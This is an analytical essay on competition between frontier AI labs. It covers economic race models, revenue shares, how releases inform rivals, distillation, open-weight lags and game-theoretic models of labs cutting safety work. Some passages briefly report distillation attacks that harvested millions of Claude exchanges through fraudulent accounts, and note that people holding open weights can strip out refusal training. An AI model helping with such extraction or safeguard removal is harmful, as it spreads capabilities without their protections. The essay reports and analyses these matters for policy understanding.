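Let $\pi$ be the leader's profit, $c$ the rate at which a follower catches up just by copying, and $\Delta$ the share of the leader's profit that a level firm would gain by moving ahead. $\Delta$ runs from one half, when level firms collude perfectly, to 1, when competition destroys all their profit. The research effort of a level firm and of a follower are then

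$$n_{\text{level}} = \sqrt{c^2 + 2\Delta\pi} - c, \qquad n_{\text{behind}} = \sqrt{c^2 + n_{\text{level}}^2 + 2\pi} - c - n_{\text{level}}.$$

With $\pi = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, going from perfect collusion to full competition raises a level firm's effort from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowers a follower's from 0.38 to 0.24. One of two level firms then takes the lead sooner and followers take longer to catch up, so one firm is ahead 73 percent of the time instead of 58 percent. As competition increases, the industry's total rate of innovation therefore rises from 0.79 to 0.80 and then falls back to 0.79. This is the inverted U the paper is best known for. It is very shallow with these numbers, although level firms and followers have large, opposite responses.

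Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and used low profit margins as a sign of competition. Patenting was highest at middling levels of competition. The result held when they used privatizations, European trade liberalization and antitrust rulings to isolate changes in competition that innovation had probably not caused. When they used research spending instead of patents, the curve had the same shape, but the estimates were not statistically significant. As predicted, technology gaps were wider in more competitive industries, and the curve was steeper where firms were closely matched.

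These are industry averages from a period when no industry looked much like frontier AI, and they don't show what a particular firm does after its rival pulls ahead. In the model, the leader can also be at most one step ahead, and the follower must draw level before it can pass. *Two Ways to the Top* drops both restrictions and still finds that firms work hardest when the gap is small. It also finds that close rivals work less hard if firms that are far behind have a cheaper long-shot method, which is in effect a second prize that makes falling behind less bad.

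### Which prize AI labs are racing for

One argument that AI is winner-take-all rests on a forecast. If AI models come to do most AI research, the lab with the best model may improve it fastest, and a lead of a few months could become permanent. Leaders who believe this would expect second place to be worth little in the long run, even if it pays well now. Sales figures can't show whether they are right, but the belief could intensify the race even if it is false, because a lab's effort depends on the prize its leaders expect.

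Scale also favours a few winners. Anthropic filed a public prospectus for selling shares in October 2026. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported that the filing listed $637 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Few companies can borrow or raise that much money. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to make up most of the frontier AI market. In late 2025, every other company devoted to developing models had annual revenue below $1 billion. That comparison leaves out Google and Meta, which can pay for AI research from their other businesses.

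If investors prefer the company that is ahead, a temporary lead can become a lasting one. When Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) described the risk that the first company to go public would gain an immediate advantage in getting chips, data centres and staff. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts thought going first could be decisive because investors might not want to fund two such large offerings at once. These are still predictions. In *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, Forlini (2026) expected OpenAI to file its own prospectus in 2027, and nothing so far shows that the delay has kept it from raising money.

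Revenue in 2026 looks much more like a divided prize. In April, Anthropic said its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. OpenAI's was about $24 billion, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. Annualized revenue is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it can be far above what a fast-growing company earned over the past year. By August, Anthropic's figure was above $65 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Forlini put Anthropic's actual revenue at $16.3 billion for the first half of the year and about $16.9 billion for the third quarter.

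These figures overstate Anthropic's lead. Epoch AI explains that when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through platforms run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so on equal accounting it would have passed OpenAI later than April, if at all. Either way, both companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year from similar products, and losing first place still left a company with a very large business.

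Market shares suggest the same thing. AlgeriaTech's *A Revenue Gap That Closed Faster Than Anyone Modeled* cites data from the payments company Ramp and the investment firm Menlo Ventures in which Anthropic's share of business spending on AI rose from 24 to 40 percent in a year while OpenAI's fell. After that rise, competitors still had 60 percent of the spending.

Customers can also leave fairly easily. Many of Anthropic's customers pay by usage and make no commitment beyond the current year, while Anthropic's computing bills are fixed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, treats this mismatch as one of the main risks for investors. When demand for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 exceeded its computing power, according to Asplund's *SOTA model nightclub hype cycle*, the service got worse, Anthropic tightened its usage limits, and developers moved back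 to OpenAI for GPT-5.5. Limited capacity makes AI more like Vickers's quantity competition, because even the lab with the most popular model can't serve everyone, and the customers it turns away go to the runner-up.

Some evidence suggests that customers stay. Sacra, which researches private companies, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers spent around nine times as much as a year earlier. But in a boom, customers can spend that much more with Anthropic and also start buying from OpenAI. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note for investors, argues that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months but that switching costs last, because companies have built Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, deep into their systems. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks that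 Anthropic still has to create such costs. If PitchBook is right, a lab could win customers during a short technical lead and keep them afterwards, which would make each release more valuable than the length of the lead suggests.

Anthropic expects its technical leads to be short. In June it said many other companies might have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (*Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026).

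Falling prices are harder to interpret. Forlini describes software engineers moving to OpenAI after it cut its prices, and Anthropic offering discounts, seemingly in response. Business customers were already looking at cheaper models in the spring, and the chief executive of one technology company told Axios, in *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), that the risk of businesses switching was "existential". A price war shows that no lab has the market to itself, but it also reduces the reward for coming second, because a lab with a merely adequate model has to sell it cheaply. If customers keep paying a premium for the best model while the prices of other models collapse, the gap between the rewards for first and second place will widen even though several labs survive.

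The second-place AI lab currently earns high revenue, but profits are less certain because computing bills are so large. The long-run prize could still go to a single winner, and labs may be racing for it while relying on revenue from a market they now share.

### What each prize predicts about a release

If labs expect one decisive prize soon, they should respond as in the original two-step race. Followers should reduce their effort when a release opens a clear lead, and every lab should work harder when a release closes one. If the prize is divided and the race happens only once, effort should change in the same directions but from a lower starting level. Followers should also be less likely to quit, since any lab that finishes gets a share. An outsider might see very little response to most releases.

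In a repeated race where the second-place lab still earns a lot, that lab should respond to a release by investing heavily in its next model, often more than the leader does, and the lead should keep changing. If second place earns little, the leader should invest more than the follower and extend its lead with each generation. OpenAI and Anthropic switched places in revenue in 2026, which fits the first pattern, but that is a single change, and revenue depends on prices and computing capacity as well as research.

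A lab that expects a decisive prize eventually, but can earn a good income in second place until then, has both a reason to keep racing and the money to do it. It should rarely quit after a rival's release, and should slow down only if the release convinces its executives that they can't catch up before the decisive stage. A lead that the leading lab itself expects to last 6 to 12 months probably won't convince them. But if a price war cuts deeply into the second-place lab's income, it may run out of money even while its executives still believe they can win.

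## What a release reveals and hands to rivals

Followers learn from a leader's release, which the races described so far leave out. In those races, a leader's progress affects a follower only by lowering its chance of winning. But a release also shows followers that something is possible and, after a few months of sales, whether customers will pay for it. Followers may also get a description of the method, the model's answers to use as training data, or the model itself. All of these make it easier to catch up, so a release can speed a follower up instead of discouraging it.

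### Proof that it can be done

Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, studied firms that don't know how hard their research problem is. When a rival completes an intermediate step, a firm falls behind and becomes less likely to win. But the firm may also conclude that the problem is easier than it had thought. Choi sums up this reaction as "If you can do that, why not me?" and notes that earlier models of races had left it out. Either the setback or the encouragement can be the larger effect.

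Suppose Birch thinks there is a probability $p$ that a certain advance is possible at all, and that achieving it would be worth $W$. As in the two-step race, effort $h$ costs $h^2/2$ a year. If the advance is possible, $h$ is Birch's hazard rate of achieving it, and if not, the effort is wasted. Birch expects to make $pWh - h^2/2$ a year, which is greatest when

$$h = pW.$$

Alder then releases a model that achieves the advance. Birch's belief in success rises to $p'$ and its remaining prize falls to $W'$, so Birch works harder if the product $p'W'$ is greater than $pW$, the product before the release.

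If Birch had thought the odds were even, its belief rises from 0.5 to 1. It then speeds up if more than half of its former prize remains. For example, if the former prize was 1, Birch's effort was 0.5. Its effort rises to 0.7 if 0.7 of the prize remains, and falls to 0.4 if only 0.4 remains.

The same doubt reverses the main result of the two-step race. When both labs knew that the first step was possible, Birch slowed from 0.35 to 0.25 after Alder completed it. If both instead give the first step an even chance of being possible, each starts at an effort of only about 0.20, and Alder's success raises Birch's to 0.25. Birch speeds up whenever its initial belief is below about two in three. (This calculation keeps the labs' beliefs fixed until one of them succeeds, and assumes that the second step is certainly possible once the first is.)

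*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms that become more pessimistic as time passes without a success, so they cut their research and may drop out. Suppose two labs start with even odds that an advance is possible, and each would have a hazard rate of 20 percent a year if it were. After two years of failure, they should put the probability that it is possible at only 31 percent. A release at that point would show that the advance is possible, so a follower would speed up even if it had lost two thirds of its prize.

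Learning that an advance is possible matters most to rivals when the advance is surprising, and most releases are not. If a lab's new model is somewhat better than its last one and uses the same methods, rivals were already nearly certain that such a model was possible, so they learn mainly that they are behind.

A firm that makes a surprising advance has a reason to hide it, and Choi suggests this may explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations. OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, which would fit this motive, but it also needed some of that time to turn its research into a product.

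Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes "four minute mile" effects, in which labs put effort into an advance once another lab has shown that it can be done. The response to Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a fairly clean example. Within seven months of its debut, a small team of academics had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold's design. It scored 80.3 on an accuracy measure where AlphaFold scored 90.2. DeepMind published its full method on the same day that the academics published theirs, so the academics can't have copied the details. But because they knew the outline, it's hard to say how much they owed to it and how much to knowing that the problem could be solved.

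### Proof that customers want it

A lab can learn what is possible from its own unreleased model, but not how many people will pay for it. Anthropic's Claude Code became generally available in May 2025. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, credits it with much of the boom in Anthropic's revenue since then. The analysis also says that when the boom began, OpenAI's competing product, Codex, was crude by comparison, and OpenAI was spending time on side projects such as web browsers.

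In the rule above, this kind of news raises a rival's estimate of the prize rather than its belief in success. If Birch learns that the market is three times as large as it thought, it may work harder even after losing half of it to Alder. Rivals also get this news more slowly, because it comes from months of sales.

Test scores alone would have given rivals a poor idea of what customers wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues ran, yet they date the era of AI agents from Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable. Rivals needed to copy the combination of the model and the software around it. A lab can improve that software without training a new model, so proof of demand may change its products well before it changes how fast the lab develops models.

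### Methods, answers and weights

Labs learn one another's methods from publications, gossip and new employees, and leaders can copy followers too. But copying a method doesn't remove most of the time and computing power needed to compete. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a new model perfectly on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving its models in the meantime. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which they probably wouldn't do if they could simply follow another lab's instructions.

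A follower with access to a model can also train another model on its answers, a practice known as distillation. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a November 2024 paper in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1. With translations, these became 10,750 examples for training a model made by Alibaba. OpenAI had released the first version of o1 two months earlier.

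Companies have done this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting them, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation, since it uses distillation to argue for tighter controls on chip sales to China. But it could see the traffic, and a switch of that size within a day would be hard to explain except as a response to the release. The switch shows that MiniMax changed its training material, but not how much sooner it finished its model.

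In July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies distil American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In September, three American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted capabilities from American models since late 2024, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

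The people involved also disagree about how much distillation matters. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's estimate lies between the two views, as it guesses, on patchy evidence, that distillation makes up for only part of such a gap. To reason well across many tasks, a model generally also has to learn from its own trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power.

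Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. If so, a rival can gain some of the leader's capability without repeating the leader's safety work.

A lab gives away most when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone can then run the model, modify it and build on it. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open-weight models. The original developer can't cut off people using the weights the way it could close a fraudulent account. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that people with the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

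### Publishing to discourage or hinder a rival

A firm may choose what to reveal with its rivals in mind. An inventor can't patent something that is already public, so a firm can block a rival's patent by publishing first. Baker, Lichtman and Kraus show that a trailing firm has an incentive to do this only if it has little chance of overtaking the leader and winning the patent itself. A leader may publish to reduce what its rival can expect to earn and so persuade it to quit. A trailing firm might also agree not to publish in return for a favourable licence.

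Publishing can also delay rivals. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) points out that an invention has to improve on everything already public, so a firm that publishes a partial result raises the standard for later inventions and prolongs the race. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Angenendt, Ganglmair and Oh, 2021) describes how a firm can announce its patent application before the patent office publishes it, giving up the short-term advantage of secrecy in the hope of deterring a rival's research.

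Frontier labs rely much more on secrecy than on patents, so blocking a patent matters little to them, and discouraging rivals is more relevant. If a lab publishes impressive scores for a model that the public can't use, rivals learn that they are behind but can't train on the model's answers. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, though it said it withheld the model because of its hacking ability. By Choi's argument, the tactic can backfire, because rivals also learn from the scores what is possible.

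Giving away a model is a closer parallel to the trailing firm's publication. A lab that can't win the market can still make it harder for the leader to charge high prices, and Cloutier and colleagues describe widespread worry that open models will turn AI into a cheap commodity. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from labs that are behind. Epoch AI reports that Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its models but keeps its best ones closed, as one would expect if it gave away only what it couldn't sell at a premium. But publishing weights also attracts users and outside developers, so a lab might do it without intending to hurt the leader.

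### How R1 followed o1

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version of o1, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, about four months later, in January 2025. R1 was not quite as good, trailing by 12 points on Cloutier and colleagues' composite score, where the best model of the period gets about 100. An updated R1 closed that gap on 28 May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

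DeepSeek had done much of the work on R1 without needing o1 as an example, even though R1 looks like an imitation. It built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model that it released on 26 December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ arithmetic operations to train, including $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ for V3. Over 80 percent of the computation therefore went into a model that DeepSeek had its own reasons to build. If V3's training took about three months, it began around the time o1-preview was released, and DeepSeek must have planned it earlier.

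o1 could have made a difference to the rest of the computation, which taught the model to reason. But Cloutier and colleagues say that every major lab was already publishing research on longer reasoning by mid-2024. OpenAI had also published related work and hired a well-known researcher in the field, so rivals could guess its direction. o1 then showed them that the approach worked in a product. It probably gave DeepSeek more confidence than information. A record of when DeepSeek began this work, and whether it expanded the work after September, would be much better evidence.

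A rival's launch date can be a misleading guide to how quickly it reproduced a technique. Epoch AI relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique behind o1 within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored almost the same as o1 on Epoch AI's index, on 24 February 2025, more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, Anthropic spent very little of that time working out how o1 was made.

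R1 gave other labs much more than o1 had, because DeepSeek published the model's weights and an account of its method. DeepSeek also trained smaller Alibaba models on about 800,000 examples from R1, a technique called distillation. This passed on a good deal of R1's skill, though much less to very small models. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) scored 72.6 percent, and one with only 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

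R1 also changed some companies' plans. Baidu cited DeepSeek when it dropped its commitment to closed models and published the weights of ERNIE 4.5. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese labs started building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many Chinese companies took just six months to roughly match the best open models. Those new labs are better evidence that releases affect rivals than R1 itself, because they had no earlier effort that would have produced the same models anyway. American labs mostly responded by changing what they launched and when.

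### How long followers take to catch up

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and scored 126 on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, scored 133 in December 2024, so open-weight models took at most 21 months to match GPT-4. They have since trailed closed models by much less.

Estimates of the recent lag range from three to ten months. Epoch AI made three of the estimates below, including the one for hacking ability in its *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 tests, nine of which had public questions.

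| Estimate | Ability tested | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | General | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

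The estimates differ partly because they define "catching up" differently. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better. Requiring the open model to score strictly higher would increase the lag from four months to six. The longer lag on private tests suggests that developers of open models train them to do well on public ones. If so, estimates based on public tests understate how far behind followers are.

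Whether the lag is growing or shrinking also depends on the measure. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era. Open models took eight and a half months to match o1-preview, but in 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 in less than five. Epoch AI's average lag rose slightly, though, and the LessWrong analysis found that the gap was smallest around R1. These results are compatible because Cloutier and colleagues time how long followers take to match the first model of each era, while the other measures track a frontier that keeps moving. Followers can match that first model sooner and still be just as far behind the newest one if leading labs also release models more often. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average in the latest era, compared with every 120 days in the one before.

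All these lags start from the day of release, so they leave out the deployment lag, which was about seven months for GPT-4. If a follower matched such a model a year after its release and released its own model without delay, it would have been about 19 months behind in development.

A very short lag between releases is evidence against imitation. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, when the public had been able to use Anthropic's Fable 5 for only 37 days. Moonshot said that K3 performed "competitively" with Fable, according to Gordon's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). If a training run takes around three months, Moonshot must have started K3 before Fable was available. Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026) reported a White House allegation that Moonshot used Fable to create K3. That is still possible, because a lab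 can train its model on another model's answers in the last stage of training. But Fable's release can't have prompted Moonshot to build K3, and most of K3's abilities probably came from earlier work.

Longer lags are harder to interpret. Followers that always trail by four to six months may be copying each release as it appears, but they would also trail by a steady amount if every lab were following much the same path and the followers had less computing power. Epoch AI favours something like the second explanation. It thinks the capability gap between American and Chinese labs has stayed fairly steady because the gap in computing power has too. One way to test the two explanations would be to see what happens when a leader stops releasing its best models. Followers that depend on copying should fall further behind, while those making the same discoveries independently should keep up.

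## Why a lab that is behind may take risks with safety

In the races described so far, a firm can go faster only by spending more or by gambling on an approach that is unlikely to work. An AI lab can also go faster by doing less safety work. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a paper written at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to invest too little in making their systems safe. Researchers have used several mathematical models to work out when this would happen. In many of them, the danger is greatest when a follower is close behind the leader, so the effect of a release depends largely on whether it widens or narrows the gap.

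### How a close follower makes the leader careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, so any increase in safety lowers its score by the same amount. The team with the highest score builds its AI, which works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

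A team gets 1 if it builds an AI that works, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival succeeds, a team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ stands for "enmity" and ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity also measures the gap between first and second prize, so $e$ can be high even if teams don't hate each other. For example, $e$ is 0.7 if second place is worth 0.3.

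Suppose Alder and Birch know each other's capabilities, and Alder is ahead by $\Delta$. If Alder chooses a safety level of $s_A$, Birch can win only by going below $s_A - \Delta$, so winning is worth at most $s_A - \Delta$ to Birch. Letting Alder win is worth $(1-e)s_A$. Birch will therefore undercut Alder if

$$s_A - \Delta > (1-e)s_A, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s_A > \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

To prevent this, Alder has to lower its own safety to $\Delta/e$. It can maintain complete safety only if its lead is at least $e$.

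For example, suppose Alder's capability is 1.2, Birch's is 0.9, and enmity is 0.5. If Alder were completely safe, it would score 0.2, and Birch could beat it with a safety level just under 0.7. Birch would prefer winning at that safety level to the 0.5 it would get if Alder succeeded. In equilibrium, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.6 and Birch chooses 0.3. Both score 0.6, Alder wins the tie, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. With a capability lead of 0.1, the chance would be 80 percent, and with a lead of 0.5 or more, it would be zero.

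Birch takes more risks than Alder but never gets to build its AI, so its carelessness does no direct harm. The harm comes from Alder, which can't be careful with Birch so close behind. In this model, a release makes the race safer if it opens a wide lead and more dangerous if it lets a follower catch up. Similarly, both labs in the two-step race spent the most when they were level.

### What each team knows

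Rivals also learn from a release how capable the leader is. Armstrong and colleagues examine the effect of this knowledge by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and $\mu$, with every value equally likely. If $\mu$ is large, differences in capability usually matter more than anything a team could gain by skimping on safety. They then compare three cases, each with safety capped at 1.

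If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose the same safety level $s$ and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises a team's chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $se$ more than losing, so this raises the team's expected payoff by $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cut also makes the team's AI more dangerous in the half of cases where the team would have won without it, which lowers the expected payoff by $\varepsilon/2$. The gain and the loss are equal when $s = \mu/2e$.

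If each team knows only its own capability $x$, the same reasoning gives $s = x/(1+e)$. A less capable team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose from an unsafe AI and takes more risks.

If both teams know both capabilities, the winner's safety is $\Delta/e$, as before. Averaging over all the possible gaps gives a chance of disaster of

$$\frac{e}{\mu} - \frac{e^2}{3\mu^2}$$

as long as $\mu$ is at least $e$. The table shows the chance of disaster in some examples.

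| Setting | Neither knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu = 2$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| $\mu = 4$, $e = 1$ | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| $\mu = 1$, $e = 0.5$ | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the first two rows, the risk is higher the more teams know. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When they know both capabilities, the winner can be dangerous whenever the two teams are close in capability, even if both are strong. As $\mu$ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close, so knowing the rival's capability adds a quarter to the risk in the first row but almost triples it in the second.

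In the last row, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer. Even the most capable team possible chooses a safety level of only 0.67 when it doesn't know its rival's capability. If it knew it was ahead by 0.5 or more, it would choose complete safety. So Armstrong and colleagues' warning about too much information applies to information about rivals' capabilities mainly when enmity is high or $\mu$ is large.

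Adding teams usually makes things worse. With five teams instead of two in the first row, the chance of disaster when everyone knows everything rises from 42 to 67 percent, because the best two of five teams are likely to be closer together. These percentages come from very simple assumptions and aren't forecasts. The model has only one race and one possible disaster, and any lead guarantees victory if the teams are equally safe.

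### When the better team can lose

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. They write about states developing military technology, but the teams face the same choice. If the scores are $k_A$ and $k_B$, Alder's chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m(k_A - k_B))},$$

where $m$ is the "decisiveness" of the race. If Alder's score is 0.3 higher than Birch's, it wins 57 percent of the time when $m = 1$, 86 percent when $m = 6$, and almost always when $m = 20$. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the limit in which $m$ is infinite.

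When luck matters a lot, cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances of winning, so teams are more careful. Luck also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. A team that learns it is far behind has less reason to cut corners, while one that learns it is close has more. In a simulation with enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect was larger when $m$ was below about 6, and the second was larger above that.

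It isn't clear whether AI labs will become more careful or more reckless when they see a rival ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be decisive when the new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most frontier models are. But enmity of 0.9 means that second place is worth only a tenth as much as first, and the second-place AI lab currently earns much more than a tenth of what the leader earns. Seeing a rival pull ahead may well make lab leaders more careful if they are thinking about today's market, but seeing a rival just ahead may make them reckless if they expect one decisive prize.

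The paper illustrates the argument with cases from the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but the Soviet Union didn't reveal how many it had. The US Air Force believed America was far behind, and America built missiles rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think openness might have prevented this buildup. Openness had a different effect when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957. The two countries were nearly level, and America hurried its own satellite into orbit within four months.

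Sputnik is the better parallel to a frontier release because it was a visible surprise from a rival that was only slightly ahead. But it is mainly evidence that America sped up. Emery-Xu and colleagues present little evidence on whether American engineers also skipped safety work. They also chose these cases to illustrate the model, not to test it.

They also consider a race in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster too. This fits AI better, because labs in second and third place also release their models. The risk is higher in this version because the loser is usually the less careful team, and each team has less reason to be safe when its rival could cause a disaster anyway. A follower's carelessness can then directly cause harm, as well as put pressure on the leader.

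Being behind doesn't always make a follower reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a follower won't use a risky technology before it catches up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the follower isn't very capable.

### More firms, and firms that wait

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms with scarce resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which helps it build AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams differ in capability but never run short of money or staff.

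When more firms share the industry's fixed supply of chips, researchers and other resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its share into speed. As a result, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose from achieving AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

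Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe costs every firm 2, and the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. The winner expects 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quits while the others carry on expects −0.8. If it stays and has a one in four chance of winning, it expects 0.15 − 0.8 = −0.65. (These numbers are only an illustration, and they assume that one firm's departure wouldn't change the risk.)

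When each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. It is also safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous if there are more firms than that. A follower that raises a lot of money after a rival's release could therefore become either more or less careful.

A release can indirectly increase the number of firms by attracting new ones. Some Chinese labs began building large models only after DeepSeek's success with R1. On this account, their arrival would have pushed every lab to favour speed.

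That prediction depends on how the model describes the race. Polborn (2025), who co-wrote the AGI paper a year later, found the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. The effect of an extra competitor therefore seems much less certain than the effect of a close one.

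Labs also choose when to launch a technology they have already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch now or spend another period testing. The first to launch gets a larger share of the market, so a firm may launch too early. But a launch also shows everyone whether the technology is safe. If the firms use similar methods and their own tests are unreliable, each may prefer to let the other go first. A lab that is behind might then respond to a rival's release by waiting to see whether anything goes wrong.

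Similar methods can also make an early launch more attractive. Launching first takes customers from a rival only if the rival's technology turns out to be safe enough to sell. If two firms use similar methods and one firm's technology is safe, the other's is more likely to be safe too. In some cases, rushing and waiting are both equilibria, and firms rush because they fear missing out.

A lab can learn from a rival's launch only if problems appear quickly. Choi and colleagues also assume that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. This is realistic for a model that runs on a lab's own computers, but a lab can't take back weights it has published.

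### An experiment on safe and unsafe development

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people in 172 pairs. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also immediately earned more points, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose unsafe development.

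The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

Even the 90 percent group had a strong incentive to make an unsafe choice. In a nine-round race, two players who are always safe tie and get 59 points each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against a safe opponent wins outright with only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and so averages about 99 points.

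Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent were no more careful than those with 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. The researchers searched the data for other patterns afterward, so their remaining findings are exploratory and need to be repeated in a new experiment.

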